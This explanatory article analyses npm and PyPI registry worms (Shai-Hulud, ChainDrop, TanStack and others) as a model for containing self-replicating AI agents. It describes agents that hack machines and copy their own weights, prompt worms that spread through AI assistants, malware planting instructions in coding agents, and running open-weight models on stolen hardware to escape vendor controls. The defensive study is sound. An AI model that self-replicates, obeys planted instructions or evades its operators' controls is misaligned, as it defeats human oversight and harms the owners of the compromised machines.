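# What package-registry worm outbreaks reveal about containing self-replicating AI agents

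## What are package-registry worms and self-replicating AI agents?

A package-registry worm is malware that spreads through the public libraries from which programmers download reusable code. It steals software publishers' credentials and uses them to place copies of itself in more software, which then infects more publishers. Since September 2025, a series of these worms has spread through npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, and at times through PyPI, its Python counterpart.

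An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task by running commands and using tools. A self-replicating AI agent sets up working copies of itself on other machines, and those copies can do the same. Researchers have built such agents and let them spread inside test networks. The registry worms spread publicly, and dated records show how fast they moved and what stopped them. Those records are relevant to containing agents to the extent that the two kinds of program depend on the same things.

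### From a maintainer to a stranger's machine

A package is a bundle of code that does some job, such as formatting dates, so that other programmers don't have to write it themselves. A package registry is a public service that stores packages for anyone to install. npm is the largest, and GitHub, the code-hosting company that runs it, reports over 30,000 new packages a day.

The maintainer of the date-formatting package is the person or organisation with the right to publish new versions of it. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) describes how a developer can become the maintainer of a new package in minutes by opening an account and running one command to upload it. npm did not require any link between a package and its public source code, so someone with a maintainer's credentials could publish a version whose code the project's other developers had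 never seen.

Many maintainers publish through a build pipeline (programmers call it CI/CD) instead of uploading by hand. When they change the source code on a site such as GitHub, the pipeline tests the change, builds the package and sends it to the registry. The pipeline has to prove that it may publish, and the older way to do this is with a publish token, a stored secret that lets a program publish packages in the maintainer's name. npm warns in its documentation that tokens can leak into logs, often carry wider permissions than the job needs, and keep working until someone revokes them (makes them invalid). GitHub plans to limit the most exposed tokens, those that skip two-factor authentication. From around January 2027, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), a program holding one will only be able to submit a version for a person to approve.

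Trusted publishing lets a pipeline publish a package without storing a long-lived token that a thief could find. The maintainer tells the registry in advance which pipeline may publish the package. When the pipeline runs, it presents a signed statement of its identity, and the registry exchanges this for what Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, describes as a short-lived and tightly scoped token. npm opened the method to all its packages in July 2025, as announced in GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). At first a package could authorise only one pipeline, so some maintainers kept an old token for releases that the method did not cover. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced the end of that limit. An attacker who gains control of an authorised pipeline can still publish through it.

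A package published from a public project this way also gets a provenance attestation, a signed record of the source code and pipeline that produced it. Users can check the record to see where the package came from, but it doesn't show whether the code is safe.

A programmer building a web shop adds a date-formatting package to the project's list of dependencies, often with a range of acceptable versions instead of an exact one. When the programmer runs npm's install command, npm picks a version within the range and downloads it, along with all its direct and indirect dependencies. Unless a lock file fixes the versions, npm can install one that was published ten minutes earlier and that nobody on the project chose.

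Zimmermann and colleagues, working with data up to April 2018, calculated that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. They also found that a very small number of maintainer accounts would have been enough to put malicious code into most of npm. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, counted dependencies for 50 popular npm projects and found an average of 83.7 packages each, with 30.9 listed by the project itself and 52.8 brought in by those packages. Arafat's count includes packages that only a project's own developers need, so the two averages are not evidence of slow growth since 2018. The projects also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 134.6, so at least one of the 50 must have pulled in nearly 300 packages. For PyPI, the same count gave an average of 10.2.

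An install script is code in a package that can run automatically when someone installs the package, so a malicious package could do harm before anyone used it. Install scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for a particular machine. But until this year npm ran them for every dependency, including indirect ones, and GitHub called them the "single largest code-execution surface" in the npm ecosystem, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). Zimmermann and colleagues pointed out that a third-party package has all the rights of the application that includes it, and that outside a browser it can read files and use the network. Version 12 of npm's install program, released in July 2026, blocks dependencies' install scripts unless the project has approved them. Because this check happens on the installing machine, older copies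 of npm still run the scripts. Malicious code can also be in the body of a package, where it runs when the application loads it.

### What makes malware a worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines a computer worm as malware that spreads through a network by copying itself onto one machine after another. The paper's standard example, WannaCry, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 without anyone having to target each one.

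Most attacks on package registries have not spread by themselves. In 2018 an attacker used a maintainer's credentials to release a malicious version of eslint-scope, a popular npm package, and would have had to repeat the work to infect a second package. In August 2025 attackers planted code in nx, a development toolkit, that collected npm and GitHub tokens from the machines it reached, but Krebs on Security (2025) reported that this code did not spread by itself. The worm Shai-Hulud, which appeared weeks later, did. When it found an npm token on a machine, it copied itself into up to 20 of the packages that the token could publish. The security researcher Nicholas Weaver called it "a supply chain attack that conducts a supply chain attack". A supply chain attack reaches victims through software they take from others.

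A registry worm is malware that uses each victim's publishing rights to place copies of itself in more packages. It has to be contained differently from WannaCry, which broke into machines through a software flaw and could be shut out by patching that flaw. A registry worm sits in the registry until machines fetch it, and fetching packages is what those machines are supposed to do. With no single flaw to patch, defenders have to remove the infected packages and revoke the stolen credentials.

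### Three meanings of "AI worm"

The phrase "AI worm" has reached the general press. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices*, reported a warning from the AI company Anthropic that worms able to take over home networks may be only months away. But people use the phrase for different things. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, complains that discussions of attacks on AI agents often conflate mechanisms that can cause the same damage but require different evidence and remedies.

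Some worms copy themselves with conventional code but target AI tools, use them or get in through them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 incidents, includes similar attacks that did not copy themselves. In these, malicious text tricked an AI agent into running a command, and a conventional remote-control program then took over. Fixing the AI tool would have blocked that way in but would not have removed the program. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* extends the category to worms that people write with AI's help, which may contain no AI.

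A prompt worm spreads as a piece of text. The historical example is Morris II, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) presented in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. An attacker sends an email containing instructions for a language model. When the recipient's AI assistant reads the email, the instructions make it repeat them in its own output and do something harmful, such as leaking personal data. The assistant's next message carries the text to another inbox, where another assistant reads it. Cohen and colleagues tested this with text and images against three models of the time: Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA. Later prompt worms go beyond email. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes one that spreads between different makes of agent through the files they store. In all of these, the models stay on hardware run by someone other than the attacker, and the operator of an infected assistant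 can filter its messages or switch it off.

Registry worms are mainly compared here with the remaining kind, an agent that copies its own model and software to new machines. Its central part is the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up an AI model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The agent harness is the software that lets the model run commands, use tools and work through a task. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) counts a replica as complete when the weights, harness and prompt have all arrived and the new copy answers requests. The paper distinguishes this from the prompt worm of Cohen and colleagues, which spreads without copying a model.

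The boundary is not always clear. When Air and colleagues tested commercial models such as Claude, the agent had no access to its own weights, so it installed an open-weight model on the target instead. That model, rather than the original, would have spread from there. Guan and colleagues built a worm that installs a full copy of its model only on machines with a suitable graphics processor (GPU). On weaker machines it installs just the harness, which sends requests to an infected machine that has the model.

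A person might release such an agent on purpose, or an agent might start copying itself on its own initiative. Air and colleagues treat these as separate threats. In the second case, an agent running on a company's guarded model would first have to get the weights out or rebuild them. Once copies are running on other people's machines, though, defenders face much the same job in either case.

### The loop they share

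GitHub divides recent registry attacks into an initial compromise, the theft of credentials and the spread to further projects. Guan and colleagues divide a worm's operation into discovery, exploitation and replication. Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones, from finding a target's web application to having a copy that responds. All three descriptions fit one cycle, in which the worm or agent reaches a host, gains rights on it, copies itself there, starts the copy and repeats.

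| Step | What a registry worm needs | What a self-replicating AI agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a host | A registry that serves the infected version, and a person or pipeline that installs it | A network route to a machine with a weakness the agent can find |
| Gain rights | A chance to run code on the machine, and a credential that can publish other packages | A working exploit or a stolen login, often with administrator rights |
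| Copy | A registry that accepts the new version | Disk space and bandwidth for weights and harness, or a public site that offers the weights |
| Start the copy | An install script that runs, or an application that loads the package | A GPU with enough memory and the software to run the model, or a connection to a copy that has them |
| Repeat | Victims who can publish further packages | More vulnerable machines within reach, some of them with GPUs |

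A self-replicating agent breaks into a machine and then copies itself there, whereas a registry worm first copies itself into the registry, and the next host downloads it. The worm therefore needs little effort to reach new hosts as long as the registry keeps serving the package. For the agent, reaching a host may be the hardest part. Air and colleagues think that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Their own experiments skipped this step by giving the agent its target's address.

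Package-registry worms and self-replicating AI agents also differ in size. The worm's copy travels as part of an ordinary package and runs on a developer's ordinary machine. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied took up about 119 gigabytes and needed two data-centre GPUs, though a smaller one in the same experiments ran on a single GPU.

Both programs also reach some machines they cannot spread from. A registry worm may steal other secrets from a machine that holds no publishing credential, but it cannot use that machine to infect another package. A self-replicating agent cannot run its model on a machine without a GPU, although the arrangement of Guan and colleagues gets around this as long as another infected machine is available to answer the agent's requests.

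A spreading program borrows or steals nearly everything in the table, and some of the owners can refuse it. A chokepoint is a service that a spreading program must pass through and whose owner can refuse it. The registry is a chokepoint for a registry worm because every new copy goes through it. Registry staff can carry out a takedown, which means removing or blocking the malicious material they host, and whoever issued a stolen credential can revoke it. Neither happens before someone notices the worm, so it spreads unopposed during the detection lag, the time from the first malicious release to the first alarm that someone can act on.

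It is less obvious which of an agent's needs someone else can withdraw. A cloud company can shut down a rented machine, and a model vendor can close the account of an agent that calls a hosted model. But Guan and colleagues designed their worm to run an open-weight model on stolen hardware, and they argue that this makes a vendor's refusals and usage limits irrelevant. Air and colleagues conclude that defenders would have to disable every copy. How far the record of the registry worms applies to such an agent depends on which of the needs in the table someone else can withdraw.

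## How does a registry worm copy itself, and what outbreaks have there been?

The registry-worm outbreaks since September 2025 have followed nearly the same cycle and differed mostly in how the attackers got hold of the first packages.

### The spreading cycle

The cycle is easiest to follow in ChainDrop, a worm that infected hundreds of npm packages in under four hours on 4 August 2026. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) describes how the security company StepSecurity ran an infected package in a controlled environment and recorded each step.

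The cycle starts when a developer or a build pipeline installs an infected version of a package. The package's install script starts a small loader, which downloads Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript. The loader then uses Bun to run the worm itself, a file of about 0.7 megabytes. The worm searches the machine's files, settings and memory for credentials. If it finds one that can publish on npm, it looks up which packages that credential covers, downloads them, adds itself and an install script to each, and publishes the results as new versions. Installing one of those versions can start the cycle again.

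The worm leaves the rest of the package unchanged, so the package still works and its users have little reason to look inside. The worm also gives each copy a higher version number, so projects that accept a range of versions can pick it up at their next install. In a May 2026 outbreak, the attackers skipped version numbers to make sure this happened. One package went from version 2.2.0 straight to 2.4.0, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

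Many infections do not spread further. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) lists the conditions in the worm's code for spreading through a stolen npm token. The token must be able to publish packages and skip two-factor authentication, and the infected machine must run Linux or macOS. GitHub plans to restrict tokens with both of these abilities.

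Backstage, an open-source project for building developer portals, had dead-end infections of this kind. Some of its automated tests create a new application and install the latest version of every dependency, ignoring the project's lock file, so they picked up ChainDrop on the morning of the outbreak. The worm ran and contacted the attackers' server, but the test jobs held no stored secrets, only a temporary GitHub token that expired when each job ended. Likhith found no evidence that the project lost any credentials.

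The worms also steal much more than they need to copy themselves. In the May outbreak, the malware targeted cloud accounts, database logins, payment-service keys and password managers, according to Unit 42.

### Copying without the attacker's server

Malware often depends on a command-and-control server, a machine from which the attacker sends instructions and collects stolen data. Defenders can sometimes stop such malware by blocking or seizing the server, but that would not have stopped these worms from spreading. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) explains that the worm of November 2025 read its own file and wrote the contents into the next package, so it could copy itself without contacting the attacker's server. Likhith reached the same conclusion about ChainDrop. npm stored and delivered the copies, and GitHub supplied Bun to machines that didn't already have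 it.

Shai-Hulud 2.0 used each victim's GitHub account to create a public repository (an online folder for code) and uploaded the stolen credentials to it. On a machine with no GitHub login, it searched GitHub for repositories that other infections had created and used a working token from one of them, so some victims' secrets ended up in another victim's account.

ChainDrop sent its stolen data to a server run by the attackers. It looked up the server's address in a contract on Ethereum, a public blockchain, so the attackers could switch servers without updating installed copies of the worm. Late on the day of the outbreak, Unit 42 watched the operator change the whole set of servers with a single Ethereum transaction. A server could also reply with new code, which the worm would run. Blocking the servers could stop the attackers from receiving stolen data and controlling infected machines,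 but copies with a usable npm token could keep publishing.

### Start-up hooks in AI coding tools

Some of the worms also spread through source code. Unit 42 describes an outbreak on 29 April 2026 in which malware in four packages from the software company SAP added files to its victims' GitHub repositories. The files included settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, and for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor.

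Both tools let a project specify commands to run when someone opens it or starts a session. Developers use these start-up hooks for routine setup, such as installing what the project needs, but ChainDrop used them to launch itself. A developer who downloaded an infected repository and started Claude Code in it, or opened it in VS Code and let the task run, could become infected without installing any package. Datadog Security Labs found that ChainDrop could write these files to up to 50 branches, or parallel versions, of a project. The worm recorded the changes under the name "claude", so they looked like an AI assistant's work in the project's history.

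The hook is an ordinary command and the AI model plays no part in this, so it would work just as well if the model behind Claude Code refused every harmful request. An earlier worm, SANDWORM_MODE, did target the models. The security company Hive Pro reports that the worm planted instructions and changed settings so that AI assistants would expose more credentials, including keys for language-model services. ChainDrop instead collected the login files of Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and several other tools directly from the disk.

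The hooks matter for containment because they are outside the registry. Even if npm removed every infected version, an infected repository could still start the worm the next time someone opened it. Blocking install scripts would not prevent this either, because the hooks run without an install.

### From stolen tokens to hijacked pipelines

npm had a warning long before the first outbreak. In March 2016 the CERT Coordination Center, a vulnerability-reporting centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a note saying that npm's design would allow a worm to spread through most of its packages. The researcher Sam Saccone had pointed out that three ordinary features were enough in combination. Install scripts ran automatically, developers stayed logged in to npm, and projects accepted new versions without anyone choosing them.

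More than nine years later, attackers built one and named it Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*. The security company Xygeni dates its discovery to 14 September 2025. Shai-Hulud 2.0 followed on 24 November and could infect up to 100 of a victim's packages, compared with 20 for the original. If it found no npm credential and no working GitHub token, even from other victims, it tried to delete everything in the user's home folder.

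Unit 42 correctly writes that every Shai-Hulud wave before May 2026 began with a stolen or phished credential, but it leaves out how the attackers obtained some of them. Datadog Security Labs traced the start of Shai-Hulud 2.0 to a suspicious change in the repository of AsyncAPI, an open-source project whose build pipelines appeared to have security holes. PostHog, an analytics company whose packages were also infected, later found that a malicious code change had exposed its npm token. By November 2025, attackers could already get in through build pipelines, although they still needed a stored token to publish.

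Several smaller worms appeared in the spring of 2026. On 20 March, Eriksen (2026) described CanisterWorm in *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise*. The worm appeared less than a day after an attack on the security scanner Trivy, and Eriksen attributed both to a group called TeamPCP. CanisterWorm is named after the "canister", a small program on the Internet Computer blockchain, that it used to find its control server. A similar worm in April, CanisterSprawl, sent stolen data to a canister, and The Hacker News reported that it carried code for infecting Python packages on PyPI. The SAP outbreak came at the end of April, and researchers named its malware Mini Shai-Hulud.

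On 11 May the attackers stole a short-lived publishing credential instead of relying on a stored token. Their first target was TanStack, a family of popular web-development libraries. The day before, they had proposed a change to its code from their own account, as anyone can with an open-source project. One of TanStack's pipelines automatically ran the proposed code, which left tampered files in a cache that the release pipeline also used. Hours later, a maintainer's ordinary change started the release pipeline, which loaded the tampered files and ran malicious code that took the credential from the pipeline's memory. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes the same method of entry.

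The infected TanStack packages carried valid provenance attestations, which Unit 42 calls the first documented case involving a worm. The attestations were accurate because TanStack's own pipeline had built the packages. Trusted publishing had left no stored token to steal, so the attackers took over the pipeline. The worm then spread from TanStack to packages from the automation company UiPath, the AI company Mistral and others, where it again used install scripts.

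On the evening of 12 May, the worm's complete source code appeared in public GitHub repositories. The repositories were later removed, but by then others could have copied the code. It included the code that spreads the worm and the tools for tampering with a pipeline's cache and extracting its credentials. Anyone with moderate skill could now run a similar attack, and copycats soon did. Unit 42 says that Miasma, which infected packages from the software company Red Hat on 1 June, derives from the published code.

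The release also made it harder to work out who was behind an attack, because features inherited from a worm's public code are weak evidence about the people using it. ChainDrop contains a message about shutting down on Russian-language machines, which Likhith reads as a sign of Russian-speaking operators. Datadog Security Labs found that the code never checks the language, and suggests that the message is a leftover from another version or a false trail.

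Miasma and ChainDrop each began with a compromised GitHub account, which the attackers used to insert malicious code into a project. The project's own pipeline then published the infected package with valid attestations. The attackers needed no npm token to infect ChainDrop's first 11 packages, which included the widely used storage library keyv. The worm then infected the other 433 packages by itself.

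Analysts disagree about whether those later copies had attestations too. Likhith describes a worm that creates an attestation for each package it infects. Datadog Security Labs found that it tries to do so only inside OpenSearch's pipeline, and that copies published with stolen npm tokens have none. Datadog's account is more specific, since it identifies the condition in the code. OpenSearch was also a victim of the TanStack outbreak, so this code may be left over from May. If Datadog is right, a missing attestation could still have exposed many of the copies, at least for packages that normally had one.

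Several smaller cases followed. On 28 August, attackers published ten malicious versions of a code-generation package. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid provenance. In September, according to Woollacott's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026), four new packages contained exactly the same malware as a 19 May outbreak that had hit AntV, a collection of charting libraries. The copies got past a malware scan that npm had introduced since May. The 111-day gap applies only to that particular file, because ChainDrop came in between, though Woollacott's article describes the worm as returning after everyone thought it was dead.

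A different worm, sckit, appeared on 23 September in packages from MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI agents. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* ("One worm seized npm and PyPI at once"), explains that it started when someone used the package, not during installation, so blocking install scripts had no effect. In the most recent case, from 8 October, attackers again added malicious files under a maintainer's name, this time to Tensorlake, and the project's release pipeline published them (The Hacker News, *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm*, 2026).

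| Outbreak | Way in | Packages | Versions | Count from | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Stolen maintainer credentials | At least 187 | About 500 | Krebs on Security (packages) | Automatic spread from one maintainer to the next |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, 24 November 2025 | Weak build pipelines and stolen tokens | 796 | 1,092 | Datadog Security Labs | Conditional wipe; reuse of other victims' GitHub tokens |
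| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | Packages with look-alike names | At least 19 | – | Hive Pro | Manipulation of AI assistants |
| CanisterWorm, 20 March 2026 | Follow-up to the Trivy attack | 47 | – | Eriksen | Control server found through a blockchain |
| CanisterSprawl, April 2026 | Stolen npm tokens | 6 | 22 | The Hacker News | Code for spreading to PyPI |
| Mini Shai-Hulud (SAP), 29 April 2026 | Trusted publishing open to a whole repository | 4 | 4 | Unit 42 | Start-up hooks in victims' repositories |
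| TanStack, 11 May 2026 | Tampered pipeline cache | 169, plus some on PyPI | 373 | Unit 42 | No stored token needed; valid provenance |
| AntV, 19 May 2026 | One maintainer's npm account | 323 | 639 | Unit 42 | Most packages within an hour |
| Miasma, 1 June 2026 | An employee's GitHub account | At least 32 | – | Unit 42 | Derived from the released source code |
| ChainDrop, 4 August 2026 | A maintainer's GitHub account | 444 | 2,212 | Likhith | Server addresses stored on Ethereum |
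| AntV malware again, September 2026 | – | 4 | – | Woollacott | Known malware got past npm's scan |
| sckit, 23 September 2026 | Tokens taken from the project's pipeline | 2 | 4 | Antipov | Starts on use, not on installation |
| Tensorlake, 8 October 2026 | Malicious code under a maintainer's name | 1 | 1 | The Hacker News | – |

### Why the counts differ

The most common mistake in reporting an outbreak's size is to confuse packages with versions. One package can have many infected versions, so the version count is usually larger. Krebs on Security counted at least 187 packages in the first Shai-Hulud outbreak. Another published figure, about 500, is a count of versions, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA and others reported it as a count of packages.

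Reports on ChainDrop also differ on whether the worm compromised over 1,300 packages or over 1,300 package versions. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives the figure as packages. A day later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gave it as package versions, which fits better with StepSecurity's count of 444 packages.

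Singapore's figure is later than StepSecurity's count of 2,212 versions, but still lower. Counts normally rise as researchers find more infected packages, and StepSecurity warned on the day of the outbreak that its total was still growing. Timing alone therefore can't explain the gap, so the two counts must be based on different lists.

Each security company sees different parts of the registry and decides for itself what to include. For the TanStack outbreak, Unit 42 counted 373 malicious versions on npm, while SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counted 404 across npm and PyPI. Even for a single victim, UiPath, one list had 57 packages and the other had 65. Datadog merged the lists of seven companies to get its count of 796 packages for Shai-Hulud 2.0. A merged list tends to be longer than any one company's, so the counts of 796 for Shai-Hulud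 2.0 and 444 for ChainDrop are poor evidence that Shai-Hulud 2.0 was the bigger outbreak.

Even an exact count of infected packages would be a poor measure of how far a worm had spread from victim to victim. In the AntV outbreak, all 323 packages came through one compromised account, so the total mostly reflects how many packages that account could publish. ChainDrop did spread between unrelated organisations, but unevenly. Of the 433 packages the worm infected by itself, 293 belonged to three scopes, the name prefixes that organisations use for their packages on npm. A worm that reaches one large company can therefore look more contagious by package count than one that reaches ten individual programmers.

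The number of infected versions is an even less reliable measure of the number of victims. Likhith found that ChainDrop had published dozens of infected versions of some packages, apparently by working through their release histories. It averaged about five versions per infected package, compared with two in the AntV outbreak.

Reports often include download figures, but these measure a package's popularity, not how many people installed the malicious version. The keyv package normally gets over 150 million downloads a week, and its malicious version was the latest one for less than two hours. Direct observations give much smaller numbers. StepSecurity searched roughly 44,000 public pipeline runs from an eight-hour period for contact with ChainDrop's server. Apart from its own tests, it found ten such runs, all from Backstage. Unit 42 detected the worm running in ten separate environments.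 These are minimum figures because neither company can see most developers' machines, but they are the only ones here that count actual infections.

Shai-Hulud 2.0 left better evidence of its victims because it published what it stole. Datadog Security Labs found that the worm had used the accounts of more than 500 GitHub users to create over 14,000 repositories of stolen data. The user count is also a minimum for the number of victims, since the worm uploaded some victims' data through other people's accounts.

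### Cases that may not be worms

In November 2025 researchers reported tens of thousands of junk packages on npm, many named after Indonesian dishes. Some called the campaign the IndonesianFoods worm, because each package contained a script that could generate and publish more packages like it. But someone had to run the script by hand, and it published from the spammers' own accounts without stealing credentials. The apparent aim was to collect rewards from Tea, a cryptocurrency scheme for open-source developers. Because the script used no victim's publishing rights, this was automated spam rather than a worm, even though it produced far more packages than any outbreak in the table.

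GlassWorm is harder to classify. In October 2025 the security company Koi Security reported malware in extensions for code editors, most of them on a public library called Open VSX. The malware stole credentials for npm, GitHub and Open VSX, and Koi described it as a worm that used these credentials to infect more extensions. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, said that the stolen credentials could help the attackers reach more extensions, but that the malware did not spread on its own. It also considered Koi's figure of 35,800 downloads inflated, partly by bots. If the Eclipse Foundation is right, a person had to carry out each new infection, and no automatic spread would have continued after the stolen credentials were revoked.

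The sckit malware could use stolen tokens to publish to both npm and PyPI, but nobody saw it spread this way. Antipov reports that the security company Aikido searched public repositories for signs of this and found none. The four infected versions all belonged to MemTensor. The malware may not have reached any machine with a useful token, or MemTensor and the registries may have removed it in time.

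## How fast do registry worms spread, and what sets the pace?

A registry worm spreads quickly through one publisher's packages and more slowly from one publisher to another. Headlines about an outbreak usually mix the two speeds. With one stolen credential, a worm can publish infected versions of hundreds of packages within minutes. Reaching another publisher takes longer because someone first has to install one of those packages on a machine that holds a usable credential. Both speeds are best documented for ChainDrop, because analysts timed many of its releases to the minute and some to the second.

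### ChainDrop's first four hours

The attackers carried out the first steps by hand. Datadog Security Labs dates the earliest malicious change in keyv's source code to 09:02:37 UTC on 4 August 2026. Over the next half hour, someone using the maintainer's GitHub account opened a proposed change, reset a release branch and deleted a test that would have started the malware. The project's pipeline then published the infected keyv 6.0.0 at 09:35:00.

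The first package that the worm infected by itself, docs-viewer, appeared at 09:38:13 under a different publisher's name. In the preceding 3 minutes and 13 seconds, a machine had installed keyv, and the worm had found an npm token there and used it. Two minutes later, according to Likhith, one of Backstage's test jobs contacted the attackers' server. Build pipelines install packages at all hours, so a popular package reaches its first victims soon after it is compromised.

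| Time (UTC) | What appeared on npm |
|---|---|
| 09:35:00 | keyv, released by the attackers |
| 09:38:13 | docs-viewer, the first package infected by the worm itself |
| 10:09–10:14 | Nine more packages released by the attackers, including flat-cache and file-entry-cache |
| 10:12 | One package from Hubsync |
| 10:19 | 42 packages from Ornikar |
| 10:28:01 | ecto, the last package released by the attackers |
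| 10:32–10:37 | Five packages from arv-bedrock, two from Deliveroo and two from Picsart |
| 10:39 | 152 packages from OneReach, in two scopes |
| By 13:20 | 141 packages from ServiceTitan, 50 from Qlik in two scopes, and 37 others |

After docs-viewer, 34 minutes passed before the worm appeared under another new name. It then reached six organisations in 27 minutes. One possible reason for the change of pace is keyv's version number. Version 6.0.0 was a major release, and most projects use version ranges that accept only smaller updates, so a project built on keyv 5 would usually have stayed on it. The packages that the attackers released from 10:09 were small updates, which those ranges accept. The timing suggests that this second batch set off the faster spread, but Likhith does not trace which package infected which company.

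The attackers had also become quicker. They took 32 minutes to get from the first malicious change to an infected keyv, but under four minutes to do the same with the second batch. A person with a hijacked account can therefore work about as fast as the worm did in its quickest step, but the worm ran on every infected machine at once, without anyone directing it.

### One credential, hundreds of releases

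A worm can publish many infected packages before it reaches a second publisher. On 11 May 2026, a worm with access to TanStack's pipeline released 84 infected versions of 42 packages within six minutes, according to Unit 42. By the end of the day, the total had reached 373 versions of 169 packages, including 127 packages from outside TanStack.

The AntV outbreak on 19 May produced 639 versions of 323 packages through a single account. Unit 42 says this took about an hour. Tech for Dev, a programming site, describes two bursts of more than 300 versions each, at 01:39 and 02:05, which would put nearly all of the releases within about half an hour. Both estimates measure how fast the worm published using one credential.

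| Outbreak | Versions | Time | Average per minute | Published through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack, first burst | 84 | 6 minutes | 14 | One pipeline |
| AntV | 639 | About 1 hour | 11 | One account |
| ChainDrop, the worm's own releases | 2,201 | 3 hours 42 minutes | 10 | 14 scopes, plus 26 packages without a scope |

ChainDrop used credentials from many organisations but published no faster, on average, than the AntV worm did with one account. The number of releases per minute is therefore almost useless for estimating how many publishers a worm has reached.

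Zscaler's *Tracking Shai-Hulud* puts ChainDrop's peak at roughly one infected package per second, about 30 times its average of two packages a minute. At the peak rate, a worm could infect all 152 OneReach packages in about two and a half minutes.

A burst like this ends when the worm runs out of packages that the credential can publish, or when it reaches a limit in its own code, such as the 20-package cap in the first Shai-Hulud. The AntV account could publish 547 packages, according to Tech for Dev, so even the largest burst of May left more than 200 of them untouched.

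Attackers can also reach such speeds without a worm. In May, a campaign called Megalodon pushed 5,718 malicious changes into 5,561 GitHub repositories in under six hours. That is about 16 changes a minute, faster than any of the averages in the table. Zscaler describes the campaign as carpet-bombing from thousands of throwaway accounts.

### From one publisher to the next

ChainDrop spread more slowly across publishers than across packages. It began with one maintainer and had reached 14 more scopes by 13:20, about 3.7 hours later. Growing from one scope to 15 takes 3.9 doublings, so the number of scopes doubled about once an hour. Over the same period, the number of infected packages rose fortyfold, from the attackers' 11 to 444.

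This estimate is rough. OneReach and Qlik each appear to own two of the listed scopes, and merging those leaves 12 further owners and a doubling time of almost exactly an hour. The 26 packages without a scope could belong to more publishers, though some, judging by names such as qlik-chart-modules, seem to belong to companies already counted. If each had a separate owner, the doubling time would fall to about 42 minutes. Integrity360, a security company, counted 452 packages instead of 444, but the eight extra packages would change the estimate only if they came from new publishers.

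The hourly average also combines a fast start with a slow finish. By 10:39, 64 minutes after the release of keyv, the worm had spread from one owner to eight, doubling every 21 minutes. In the remaining two hours and 41 minutes, it reached only about five more. According to The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate*, ServiceTitan and Qlik were among the companies hit within two hours, so the worm may have reached very few new victims after about 11:35. npm began removing infected versions at 10:39, and the worm may also have been running short of publishers with the kind of token it needed.

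GitHub data show the same gap between activity and victims. Unit 42 found 453 public repositories that matched ChainDrop's pattern for uploading stolen data, but only five accounts owned them.

### When does an outbreak shrink?

Two quantities from epidemiology help separate growth from speed. The generation time is the time from one infection to the infections it causes. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that each infection causes before someone stops it.

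If R is 2 and each generation takes an hour, one infected publisher leads to 16 new ones in the fourth hour. If each generation takes a day, the same growth takes four days, which gives defenders far more time to respond. If R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the one before, and the outbreak dies out whether its generations take minutes or days.

In the simplest model, every active infection causes b new infections per hour, and defenders stop it after D hours on average. Then:

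R = b × D

An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1, so defenders have to keep D below 1/b. For a registry worm, an infection is a publisher whose credential the worm is using. Defenders have stopped the infection once nobody can install the infected packages and the worm can no longer publish new ones.

ChainDrop infections doubled once an hour on average, which corresponds to a b of about 0.7 new infections per infected publisher per hour, ignoring the infections that defenders stopped along the way. The time limit, 1/b, is then about 86 minutes. Suppose ten publishers are infected. If defenders stop each infection after one hour, R is 0.7, so the ten cause seven new infections, those seven cause about five, and the outbreak ends after roughly 23 new infections. If defenders take three hours, R is 2.1, so the ten cause 21 new infections, followed by 44 and then 93 in the next two rounds.

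The result depends heavily on which part of the morning is measured. During the first 64 minutes, b was about 2. At that pace, if defenders took an hour to respond, each generation would be twice the size of the last, so they would have to stop each infection within half an hour to keep the outbreak from growing. The lower figure of 0.7 probably understates how fast a worm spreads when nobody is resisting it, because it includes the hours when npm was already removing packages.

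The same condition applies to other things that copy themselves. For an AI agent that copies its own model, b would depend on how long the agent takes to break into a machine and copy its weights there.

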